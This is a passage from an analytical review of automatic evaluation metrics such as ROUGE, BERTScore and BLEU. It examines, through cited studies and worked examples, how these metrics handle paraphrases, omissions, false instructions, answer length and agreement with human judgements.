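|---|---|---|---|
| Full brief | 0.8689 | 0.8599 | 0.8644 |
| Title, problem, findings and methods | 0.8721 | 0.8612 | 0.8666 |
| Title, problem and findings | 0.8829 | 0.8551 | 0.8688 |
| Title and problem | 0.8828 | 0.8174 | 0.8489 |
| Title only | 0.8738 | 0.7839 | 0.8264 |

The first deletion removed the policy implications, the part a policymaker would act on, and F1 rose slightly. F1 was highest with half of the brief missing. Even recall rose after the first deletion. If the vectors were fixed, this could not happen, because removing tokens can only remove possible matches. The remaining tokens' vectors must therefore have changed when the text around them did.

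Wu and colleagues emphasize that a title alone still scored 0.8264, which is less surprising given that even unrelated sentences get high raw scores. The more serious problem is that F1 rose as useful content disappeared. This result comes from a single brief, so the size of the effect could be quite different for another text, but the pattern matches what He and colleagues found with 100 articles.

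He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Giving recall more weight would help detect missing steps, but recall does not penalize additions. When they submitted an entire news article as its own summary, rescaled BERTScore recall was 0.332, compared with 0.266 for the human-written summary. F1 did penalize the extra text, scoring the article at 0.065 and the human-written summary at 0.223. Likewise, an answer that contained every step of the reference plus an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia could have excellent recall.

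Counting words can track missing or irrelevant text better than comparing embeddings. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, compared five commercial embedding models with ROUGE and three other older measures. They deleted passages from documents or inserted irrelevant ones, then measured how closely each similarity score fell in proportion to the damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, ROUGE scored 0.875 and the best embedding model 0.794. Word overlap suits this test because the altered text is otherwise a copy, so deleting a tenth of the words removes about a tenth of the matches. When the candidate answer is worded differently from the reference, an omission is much harder to distinguish from a rewording.

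### Rewording

Overlap metrics penalize a correct answer for each word it doesn't share with the reference. Wu and colleagues rewrote the five policy implications of the central-bank brief with different grammar and phrasing. Comparing the two versions gave a ROUGE-1 of 0.406, a ROUGE-2 of 0.161 and a ROUGE-L of 0.232. The researchers describe the versions as identical in meaning, which is nearly true, although "underlying economic risks" became "economic fundamentals". This is again a single example, and the researchers did not report BERTScore for the rewording or ROUGE for the deletions, so we can't compare the two metrics on the same change.

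Under ROUGE-1, two harmless synonyms lower the score more than one word that makes the answer wrong, so a wrong answer that stays close to the reference will often score higher than a correct paraphrase. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tests metrics on this kind of choice. Each metric compares a reference with two candidates, one a paraphrase with the same meaning and the other a near-copy with an error, such as a wrong number, a negation or a missing word.

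ROUGE-1 can score a wrong figure above the right one written in words. In one example, the reference is "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year". A paraphrase replaces "$100 billion" with "one hundred billion dollars", and a near-copy replaces it with "$814 billion". The paraphrase shares 10 of its 13 words with the 11-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 10 / (13 + 11), or 0.833. The near-copy shares 10 of its 11 words and scores 2 × 10 / (11 + 11), or 0.909, even though its figure is $714 billion too high.

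Chen and Eger ran such comparisons on translations and summaries, with about 2,000 examples of each type of error in their largest datasets. BLEU, ROUGE, MoverScore and BERTScore all performed at or below chance.

Defenders of BERTScore usually argue that contextual embeddings reduce the paraphrase problem, and there is evidence for this. BERTScore did clearly better than ROUGE-L on the word-swapped questions described earlier. Chen and Eger also cite a study of translation metrics by Karpinska and colleagues (2022), in which BERTScore did far better than BLEU and ROUGE and usually chose correctly more than 95% of the time.

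Chen and Eger attribute the conflict between the 95% and chance-level results to the choice of pairs. They made the correct candidate look as different from the reference as possible and the wrong one as similar as possible. Real candidates will often be less extreme, so this result doesn't measure BERTScore's error rate in ordinary use. But instructions can come close to these conditions. For example, one model may reproduce a popular recipe it has learned but get one quantity wrong, while another correctly explains how to make the same dish in different words.

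Newer embedding models have not solved this problem. Goel and colleagues made harmless changes to long documents, such as typos and synonyms, and harmful ones, such as negations and altered facts. A metric passed if it rated the harmlessly changed document most similar to the original, the document's summary next, and the harmfully changed document least similar. The best embedding model passed in 31.9% of cases, the worst in 1.1%, and ROUGE in 17.8%. A simple measure based on the number of characters that must change to turn one text into the other scored highest, at 33.3%.

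These conditions are very strict. A long document with one altered fact shares much more with the original than a short summary does, so a metric can fail without ever scoring the altered fact above the typo. The results still show that similarity to a text and agreement with its claims are different properties, even for recent models.

### False answers to cooking questions

In *Decoding the Metrics Maze*, Frummet and Elsweiler (2024) tested the metrics on 298 questions, such as "How much fat should I reserve?" They selected these from questions that 95 people had asked aloud while following recipes in a simulated cooking session. Each question had correct answers in three styles. The short answer gave only the essential information ("1 cup"), the conversational answers put it in a sentence or so, and the passage was the whole recipe step. Two people and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 each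 wrote a conversational answer.

The researchers then had GPT-3 rewrite correct short and conversational answers to make them factually wrong. For false passages, they used random passages from elsewhere in the dataset. They scored each answer against the other answers to the same question, using ROUGE, BERTScore, semantic answer similarity (SAS) and other metrics. In SAS, a language model trained on pairs of texts rates how similar two answers are. The table shows average scores as percentages.

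| Answers | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | METEOR | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 38.67 | 90.36 | 58.63 | 68.53 |
| Short, false | 13.35 | 92.59 | 26.25 | 42.83 |
| Conversational, correct | 54.68 | 93.41 | 61.99 | 78.85 |
| Conversational, false | 58.39 | 94.42 | 56.52 | 56.67 |
| Passage, correct | 45.02 | 90.54 | 32.87 | 67.45 |
| Passage, false | 15.56 | 84.67 | 21.07 | 44.43 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore both scored false conversational answers higher than true ones. METEOR and SAS correctly scored the true answers higher. All four differences were statistically significant, but the gap was about 22 points for SAS and only 5 for METEOR.

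The false answer about the fat was "You should reserve 2 cups of fat". One person's correct answer was "After skimming off the fat, 1 cup should be left behind", and another's was "According to the recipe you should reserve about 1 cup of the solid fat". With the second person's answer as the reference, the false answer shares five of its seven words and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.476. The first person's answer also shares five words, but out of 11, and scores 0.400. The false answer scores higher because it is shorter and happens to use the verb "reserve".

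ROUGE-L worked better on short answers because an error changes most of the text. For example, the false version of "1 cup" was "a tablespoon", which shares no words with it. BERTScore was higher for false answers even when they were short, at 92.59 against 90.36 for correct ones. Frummet and Elsweiler write that all the metrics fell for false short answers, but their table shows that BERTScore rose.

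Every metric did well on passages, but this was an easy test because a random passage usually concerns a different step or dish. A metric can score it low on topic alone, as one would expect from Deutsch and Roth's results. The false conversational answers, however, stayed on topic and were in the style that cooks preferred. When 32 people rated correct answers from 1 to 5, conversational answers averaged between 4.22 and 4.53, short answers 3.97 and passages 3.00.

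GPT-3 made the false answers from correct ones, so they kept much of the correct answers' wording. A model that makes a mistake without being asked to might phrase the whole answer differently or get several things wrong, which could make its overlap with the reference much lower. The researchers checked GPT-3's correct answers by hand but don't describe checking the false ones. They also don't say whether the references for a false answer included the correct answer it was made from. If they did, the false answers had an advantage over the correct ones, because only the false answers had a near-copy among their references.

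The results are also averages over all 298 questions, so they don't show how often a false answer outscored the correct answer to the same question. The experiment is good evidence that ROUGE-L and BERTScore can score false instructions above correct ones when the error is small and the wording is familiar. It can't be used to estimate how common such errors are in any model's output, especially a current model's, since GPT-3 is several generations old.

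### More than one right method

The cooking questions each had one right answer, because the recipe specified it. Many requests for instructions do not. Suppose that the reference for unblocking a sink is "Remove the trap under the sink and clean it", and consider two candidates:

| Candidate | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Push a plunger up and down over the drain. | 2 | 0.222 |
| Remove the trap under the sink and clean it with the tap running. | 9 | 0.818 |

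The plunger is a good method, but removing the trap with the tap running will flood the cupboard. Better embeddings would not solve this problem, because the plunger instructions mean something different from the reference. Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give them a low score.

The same objection applies to a stricter standard that Chen and Eger propose. They argue that a good candidate should be equivalent to the reference, each implying the other, and they test this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Combining these models with existing metrics made the metrics 15% to 30% more robust to the errors in their tests. That helps catch a wrong number or a stray "not". But instructions for using a plunger don't imply instructions for removing a trap, so a strict equivalence test would reject one method if the reference described the other,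 even though both work.

More references can help if they describe different methods. Frummet and Elsweiler had several references for each question, but these stated the same fact from the same recipe in different words. Ten rewordings of the trap method would not raise the plunger answer's score much. Even with a reference for each common method, a good but unusual answer would score low.

### When the reference is wrong

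Reference-based metrics treat the reference as correct, an assumption that Deutsch and Roth state explicitly for summaries. If the reference contains an error, a candidate that repeats it gets credit, and one that corrects it loses credit.

How much a correct candidate loses depends on the error in the reference. Suppose a 300-word reference recipe tells the cook to heat chicken to 145°F, when the US government recommends 165°F. A candidate that copies the recipe but corrects the temperature still has a ROUGE-1 of 0.997, because changing one number barely affects the score. An exact copy with the unsafe temperature scores slightly higher. The loss is much greater if the whole method in the reference is wrong or out of date. For example, after a company redesigns its website, an old guide to closing an account may describe menus that no longer exist. A candidate that describes the new menus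 could share little wording with that guide, while a candidate from a model that learned the old page could match it almost exactly.

Having a language model write or revise references adds another source of error. Of the 85 published briefs in *Sci2Pol*, 20 lacked clear sections on the policy problem and the study's methods, so Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model write those sections from the paper, the brief's section on the research problem and data, and three expert-written examples. Experts reviewed the results, but the researchers acknowledge that these references may be less reliable than the others. When references come from the web, their errors may not cancel out over many questions, because a model that learned from the same faulty pages would repeatedly score higher for matching them.

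## What does a particular score, or a gap between two scores, mean?

To interpret a BERTScore of 0.86, a reader needs to know what an irrelevant answer would have scored under the same conditions, because the scale has no fixed zero and even unrelated texts get high scores. Even when the reference is sound, the score does not mean that the answer is 86% right or 86% similar to the reference.

### Answers to the wrong question

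*What Comes Next?* (2026), which tests systems that continue a story, shows how narrow the range of BERTScores can be. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average BERTScores of its 32 configurations ran from 8.02 to 9.08, while their average scores from language models acting as judges ran from 3.30 to 9.39. Configurations that the judges preferred still tended to have higher BERTScores. The narrow range is mainly a problem for someone who sees only one score, since even the lowest, 8.02, looks respectable.

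Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, measured the scores that irrelevant answers receive. They collected questions from r/AskReddit, a Reddit forum for open-ended questions such as "What is the least stressful job?", and had five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each in under 50 words. They dropped every question that any model had declined to answer, which left 11,528. The references were the replies people had posted, with a median of 14 per question. For the baseline, the researchers scored each set of replies against a model's answer to a different question. These mismatched answers have the same lengths and style as the correctly paired ones.

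The models' real answers averaged between 0.853 and 0.866 on raw BERTScore F1, and the mismatched answers averaged 0.842. With that floor as the baseline in the rescaling formula, a raw score of 0.86 becomes:

(0.86 − 0.842) / (1 − 0.842) = 0.11

The score is therefore only about a ninth of the way from an irrelevant answer to a perfect match.

A general-purpose baseline gives a higher rescaled score. The software's example for English implied a baseline of about 0.831, which rescales a raw 0.86 to 0.17. The rescaled scores in *RECOM* imply a baseline of about 0.817, which rescales it to 0.23. The baselines differ because *RECOM* uses vectors from layer 12 of RoBERTa-large instead of the default layer 17, so raw scores from the two layers are not directly comparable.

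Even after the standard rescaling, the mismatched answers averaged 0.138 instead of 0, mostly because of the number of references. BERTScore keeps the score for the best-matching reference, so an irrelevant answer to a question with 14 replies has 14 chances to resemble one of them. When Krishnappa and colleagues averaged over the replies instead, the mismatched answers scored between about −0.02 and 0.03. Adding references raises the scores of irrelevant answers as well as relevant ones, so scores from before and after the addition can't be compared.

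ROUGE has a floor too. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) measured it on ELI5, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores multiplied by 100.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
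| The researchers' model | 24.4 |

Copying the question scored almost as well as a person's answer, so a ROUGE-L of 20 on this test can come from text with no answer in it. The model scored higher than both, but when volunteers compared its answer with the human one, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the model's 14%, with ties making up the rest. The ROUGE-L comparison is slightly unfair to the human answers, because people on Reddit can read earlier replies and may deliberately add something different. The model also predates ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models answer.

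### Telling models apart

An evaluator may want a metric to show that an answer is relevant, or to show that one model is better than another. Krishnappa and colleagues found that a metric can do well at one of these and badly at the other. They measured both with *Cohen's d*, which expresses a difference relative to how much it varies. For two models that answer the same questions:

d = mean of the differences in score / standard deviation of those differences

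By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the differences follow a bell curve, the side with the higher average wins on about 98% of questions when d is 2, about 74% when d is 0.63, and about 54%, which is close to chance, when d is 0.1.

Whole-sentence cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones very well, with an effect size (d) of about 2, but d was below 0.1 between any two models. BERTScore precision was weaker at detecting mismatched answers, with a d of about 0.8, but seemed much better at ranking models, with a d of up to 0.63.

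That ranking mostly reflected answer length. The shorter a model's average answer, the higher its precision, without exception. To control for this, the researchers fitted one straight line that predicted precision from word count across all 57,640 answers, then subtracted the prediction from each score. The largest d between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for BERTScore F1, but only from 0.37 to 0.34 for MoverScore.

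If the models with shorter answers really were better, adjusting for length would remove some of their advantage. But the floors for the individual models support the same conclusion without relying on a fitted line. The table shows rescaled BERTScore F1.

| Model | Average words | Real answers | Mismatched answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
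| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Qwen scores 0.07 higher than Granite when both answer the right question and 0.06 higher when both answer the wrong one, so almost all of its lead does not come from what its answers say about the question.

Three other language models also judged the answers to 1,000 of the questions. These judges easily distinguished real answers from mismatched ones, but found little difference between the five models in how well their answers reflected people's replies (d of at most 0.16). Their relevance scores differed more between the models (d of up to 0.57), but favoured those with longer answers, whereas BERTScore favoured those with shorter answers.

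Some of *RECOM*'s findings may not carry over to instructions. Its answers are short opinions, many of them a single sentence, so they can't fail the way instructions can when someone follows them. The judges were language models, and the researchers had not checked their scores against human ratings. *RECOM* also had no independent ranking of the five models it compared. The models may be about equally good, in which case their close cosine similarity scores would be accurate.

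A wrong-question floor is also easy to beat. Krishnappa and colleagues point out that beating it shows only that an answer's content is related to the replies, not that the answer is good. Someone evaluating instructions could set a harder test by scoring answers to a similar question, such as how to replace a bathroom faucet when the reference is about a kitchen one. Correct answers with an essential step deleted would be an even harder test. If a metric scores these about the same as the intact answers, a high score is no evidence that the essential step is there.

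### Length can help or hurt

*RECOM*'s replies averaged only 19 words, which helped the models that wrote briefly. On ELI5, longer answers did better. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* reports what happened when the researchers cut every answer from their model to a fraction of its length:

| Share of the answer kept | Average tokens | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 187 | 24.4 |
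| First half | 93 | 23.4 |
| First tenth | 18 | 17.4 |

Repeating the first tenth until it reached the original length raised the score only from 17.4 to 18.2, so most of the gain came from new words, not length alone. But new words can raise the score just by being on topic, so a model that gives complete instructions in six short steps could score lower than one that adds background to the same steps.

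Two models' answers can also have the same F1 and very different lengths. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) gives an example from news summarization, where one system's summaries were about 40% longer than another's although their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were very similar. Suppose a reference has 100 words. A 100-word candidate that shares 50 of them has an F1 of 2 × 50 / 200, or 0.5. A 140-word candidate that shares 60 has an F1 of 2 × 60 / 240, which is also 0.5. The longer candidate has ten more words from the reference and 30 more that are not in it. The paper recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

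### When a gap is too small to mean anything

A gap between two models' scores can be repeatable on new questions and still not reflect any difference that people would notice. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) investigated this for news summaries in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. In the recent papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement over earlier systems was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two collections of human ratings agreed with ROUGE scores on which of two systems was better.

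| Collection | Systems | Tau for all pairs | Tau for pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

For gaps of the size that researchers usually report, ROUGE did about as well as guessing. Its respectable overall agreement came mostly from easy pairs, where one system was 5 or 10 points ahead. BERTScore handled small gaps better, but its accuracy also dropped. On SummEval, its tau fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth, or from nearly nine in ten pairs ordered correctly to about seven in ten.

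Adding test questions does not solve this, because a ranking can be stable and still disagree with people about close pairs. When Deutsch and colleagues averaged each metric over all 11,490 articles in the test set instead of the 100 or so that people had rated, the variance of the averages fell by about 99% and the metrics' rankings became almost constant. Significance tests call for the same caution, because with as many questions as *RECOM* has, even a tiny difference in average score will usually be statistically significant.

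The near-zero figures are uncertain. SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those have scores within 0.5 points of each other, so a tau of 0.08 means roughly 13 pairs in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. The human rankings also changed somewhat depending on which articles people rated, and it may not be clear from the ratings which of two very similar systems is better. Deutsch and colleagues call the figures their best estimates and add that steady gains in ROUGE over several years probably did reflect better summaries.

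There is no reason to think that half a point is the right threshold for recipes or repair guides. The general problem still applies, because anyone choosing between two current models is likely to be comparing models with similar scores. Setting a trustworthy threshold for instructions would require human comparisons of models whose scores are that close.

### Software and settings

Some gaps come from the software, as candidate C's two ROUGE-L scores in the power-switch example showed. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most of the reported scores could not be reproduced because the papers left out essential settings. It also found that thousands of papers had used unofficial ROUGE packages whose errors produced incorrect scores. Authors rarely cite the software they used, so a reader usually can't tell which scores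 are wrong.

BERTScore has fewer competing versions, but its scores also depend on details that papers may not mention. According to the documentation by Zhang and colleagues, scores can change with the version of the Transformers library, which runs the encoder, and with which of two programs splits the text into tokens. RoBERTa also creates extra tokens when a text has several spaces in a row, so the indentation in a list of steps could alter the score. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing the extra spaces. BERTScore releases before 0.3.10 had a bug that could give an empty answer a recall above zero.

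To make a score interpretable, an evaluator has to state the exact variant of the metric, the software and its version, and any options such as stemming. For BERTScore, the code that the program prints records most of this, including whether the score is rescaled. Readers also need the number of references and how the evaluator combined them, the lengths of the candidates and references, and the score of a suitable floor. Krishnappa and colleagues add that if candidates and references differ in length by more than a factor of two, evaluators should publish length-adjusted scores beside the ordinary ones. (None of this puts a limit on how many answers are wrong, which takes a sample that people have checked.)

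In *RECOM*, Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored 0.27 on rescaled BERTScore F1, using layer 12 of RoBERTa-large and the best match among all the replies to each question. The model's answers to the wrong questions scored 0.18. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 12 words, and the replies averaged 19.

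## How closely do the scores follow human ratings?

ROUGE has agreed with human ratings on nine in ten pairs of answers in some published comparisons and done no better than chance in others. Much of this variation comes from differences between the studies in answer length, the range of answer quality, who the raters are and what they judge. In all of the studies, people read the answers without acting on them, so even perfect agreement would not show whether the instructions work.

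### Short answers and long ones

*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) compared metrics with human ratings on 20 tasks, from picking a label to writing a title, with 15 examples of each. The researchers trained three open models on English instructions, Swedish instructions or a mixture. This gave 12 combinations of model and test language, and 3,600 answers. Three bilingual raters scored each answer from 1 to 3 for naturalness, relatedness and correctness. The researchers compared the metrics with the majority rating for correctness.

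People gave both answers the same rating in about 56% of the English pairs, and Kendall's tau gives a metric no credit for recognizing a tie. The researchers therefore used *pairwise accuracy*:

pairwise accuracy = pairs on which the metric and the raters agree / all pairs

A metric and human raters agree on a pair of answers if both score the same answer higher or both score the two as tied. Metric scores are rarely identical, so a gap below a set threshold counts as a tie. For ROUGE-L, the threshold was 0.061. Suppose people rate answers X, Y and Z as 3, 3 and 1, and their ROUGE-L scores are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42. The metric correctly ties X and Y and ranks X above Z, but it wrongly ties Y and Z, so its pairwise accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67.

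On short English answers, ROUGE-L's agreement with human ratings was 0.90, close to the 0.93 for GPT-4 with the reference in its prompt. On long answers, ROUGE-L's agreement fell to 0.48, compared with 0.54 for BERTScore and 0.58 for GPT-4.

The figures for long answers are weaker than they look. A metric that called every pair a tie would be right whenever people rated the two answers equally, which was 56% of the time across the English tasks. If ties were about as common in the long-answer tasks, BERTScore did slightly worse than that and GPT-4 slightly better. Doostmohammadi and colleagues call BERTScore's performance on long answers strong, which is fair only in comparison with GPT-4's. (The share of ties varied considerably between tasks, so this is a rough check.)

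ROUGE-L suits short-answer tasks because a correct answer often matches the reference word for word. But a wrong label can also score well. In one task, the possible answers are "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A", so any wrong choice shares two of its three words with the right one and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.67. ROUGE-L's pairwise accuracy was 0.07 lower in Swedish than in English, perhaps because the models sometimes answered with a synonym of the expected label.

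The "long" answers include titles and reworded questions, and their references are often a single sentence. Repair guides can be worded in far more ways, so there is little reason to expect the scores to match human ratings better on them, but the researchers did not test any.

Metrics also agree less with human ratings when a long answer is compared with a short reference. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compares metrics with human judgements of 1,200 answers to factual questions, 300 from each of four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. At least two graduate students marked each answer correct or incorrect, and they judged 961 correct. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings match, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match.

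| Method | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.67 |
| Word recall | 0.60 |
| METEOR | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.39 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.21 |

The references averaged two or three words in two of the three question sets and 11 in the third, while the models often wrote whole sentences. For example, the answer "One Direction are from London, England" has a recall of 1 against the reference "London, England", but its four extra words lower its F1 to 0.5. Of the 961 correct answers, 448 had an F1 of 0.3 or less, and 61% of those scored low because they were more elaborate than the reference.

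Switching from F1 to recall reversed the ranking of two models on questions from Google searches. A model trained specifically for these questions had an F1 of 53.9, against 16.2 for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 had the higher recall, at 58.0 to 54.5.

Recall's success with short factual answers probably does not carry over to instructions. An answer that contains both words of a two-word fact nearly always states that fact, but an answer that contains the words of a recipe hundreds of words long may not give the same instructions.

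### Wide and narrow ranges of quality

As with the news summaries, a metric can rank unequal models more easily than similar ones. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *SEMSCORE*, ranked 12 models on 252 instructions, ranging from suggesting blog posts to coding and formal logic. Human raters graded each answer from A to D, and the metrics compared each answer with a single one written by a human expert. Their proposed metric, SemScore, is whole-sentence cosine similarity with a particular encoder.

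Twelve models make 66 pairs, so each value of Kendall's tau corresponds to a number of pairs in the right order:

| Metric | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 62 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 61 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 59 |
| BLEU | 0.667 | 55 |

This is strong system-level agreement, but the models varied widely in quality. They included GPT-4 as well as the original GPT-3 and LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The next table shows only the five models that people ranked highest, and where each metric ranked them among all 12.

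| Model | People | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| text-davinci-001 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Among these five models, ROUGE-L puts only five of the ten pairs in the same order as the human ranking, as random guessing would on average. BERTScore matches on seven pairs and SemScore on eight. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The human ranking could also have been affected by differences in how strictly people graded, because one expert did most of the grading for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, while other people had graded the text-davinci models for an earlier study.

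Comparing scores with ratings answer by answer also reveals less when the answers are similar in quality. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) tested 100 answers from a French-language system built on Llama models. The answers described plant features, such as the colour of the hairs on a leaf. A biodiversity expert rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and use of botanical terms.

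The correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore, so even BERTScore accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. All three correlated more strongly with relevance, up to 0.42 for BERTScore. This fits the earlier evidence that the metrics mostly reflect whether two texts share a topic.

However, the average accuracy was 4.74 out of 5. The 100 answers lost 26 points in total, so at least 74 of them had a perfect score. A metric could correlate highly with ratings that vary this little only if it also gave nearly all the answers the same score. The result is fair evidence about a system that is usually right, but the same metrics might follow human ratings more closely on a mixture of good and terrible answers.

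Two of the answers show how errors in scoring individual answers arise. One correctly described the hairs under a leaf as white, in a full sentence that also called them dense and semi-erect. The reference was "The hairs are white", and the answer's BERTScore was 0.80, although the expert gave it 5 for completeness. Another answer listed the organs in a plant description but omitted the peduncle, the stalk that bears the flowers. Its BERTScore was 0.96, and the expert gave it 4 for completeness.

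### Experts and other readers

In the earliest of these studies, *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, volunteers preferred human answers on ELI5 to a model's answers, although the model's had a higher ROUGE-L. They also preferred the human answers to those from a version of the model that produced more varied text, by 72% to 17% in 283 ratings. The researchers warn that people find it hard to judge long answers on technical subjects, so these votes are an imperfect standard.

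For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers, some written by people on Reddit and some by GPT-3, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Xu and colleagues then measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer the human judge had chosen. They repeated this with factuality judgements from two earlier studies, including one of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that used web pages to write its answers.

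| Method | Experts' overall choice | Factuality, WebGPT against people | Factuality, model against model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Choosing the longer answer | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5. The figures for ROUGE and BERTScore in the first column are based on 109 pairs, so their margin of error is about 0.09 and neither metric was clearly better than chance. Choosing the longer answer did better than either metric. Experts agreed with one another on 80% of pairs, so the metrics had plenty of room to improve.

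The factuality columns are more relevant to correctness, and in them only BERTScore, at 0.61, is much above chance. These answers come from models that predate ChatGPT and make mistakes that current models rarely make. The metrics' formulas have not changed, but a new test on current answers could give different figures.

The standard a metric has to meet can also depend on who the raters are. Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations by their experts and 50 by the paid non-experts who had judged WebGPT's answers. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 cases for experts and 6 for non-experts. Non-experts were more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or had specific details, which they could see without knowing the subject. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

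*MORQA* (2025) compares metrics with expert ratings of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. Medical professionals wrote at least two reference answers for each question, which should help a metric when several answers are valid. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore still often failed to distinguish between high-quality answers. Language models acting as judges followed the experts' ratings more closely.

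### What the raters judge

Software documentation resembles a recipe or a repair guide much more than a question about leaf hairs does. De Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025) studied 72 answers about a Nokia product that lets programmers control features of a mobile network in *Generative AI for Technical Writing*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model each answered 12 prompts at two settings, with access to the product's documentation. Some of the answers were whole pages of documentation.

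A professional technical writer started each answer at 1 and subtracted 0.25 for a minor error, 0.5 for a significantly misleading one, and 0.75 for one that could harm the company's image. An answer could therefore lose more points for omitting a privacy reminder than for misleading the reader about how to use the product. That may be a sensible policy for a company, but it means the total is not a measure of correctness.

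The researchers analyzed the scores as a network, in which a weight near 0 indicates little association. The writer's score had a weight of 0.27 with a GPT-4 judge, 0.20 with word recall, 0.13 with ROUGE-L F1 and −0.33 with BLEU. These weights usually measure the association between two scores after accounting for all the others, so they aren't comparable with the ordinary correlations above. BLEU's negative weight may mean only that, among answers with similar ROUGE and word overlap, the writer tended to prefer those with lower BLEU. The weights are also imprecise because they come from one rater and 72 answers to 12 prompts.

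One disagreement especially relevant to instructions concerned a prompt that asked for an example of attaching a device to a "slice", a reserved part of the network. GPT-4's answer left out the documentation's warning that the slice must already be active. The GPT-4 judge scored the answer 0.25, partly because of this omission. The technical writer gave it 1, reasoning that the warning belonged on a full documentation page and that the question was only about attaching the device. Both positions are defensible, but a programmer who followed the answer without an active slice would fail, and a metric that agreed perfectly with the writer would still score the answer 1.

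Neither the technical writer nor the botanist gave actionability a separate score. Completeness comes closest, but an answer about a plant can be complete without giving any instructions.

### Agreement with preferences

The best evidence for the old metrics comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They took about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to their own prompt and choose the better one. They then ranked each pair of answers by BLEU score, using reference answers written by stronger language models.

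For comparison, the researchers also tested two reward models, which are language models trained on people's past choices to predict which answer people will prefer.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Larger reward model | 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both) |
| Smaller reward model | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
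| BLEU, one reference by a very small Qwen model | 60.9% |

With a single reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU exceeded 72%, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well. Gemini's references probably did worse because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, so many of their words had no match.

BLEU clearly reflects more than length, including some factual content. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score, like the reference, had a heading for each language and gave the figure 6.1 billion.

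These results differ from those of Xu and colleagues for several reasons. The references came from much stronger models than most of those that wrote the answers, so resembling a reference was a sign of quality. It may be a weaker sign when the answer comes from a model as good as the one that wrote the reference. The researchers also removed pairs that users had called a tie, which are the hardest to predict, and answers of more than 512 tokens, which would include many full procedures. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where a correct solution can take many forms.

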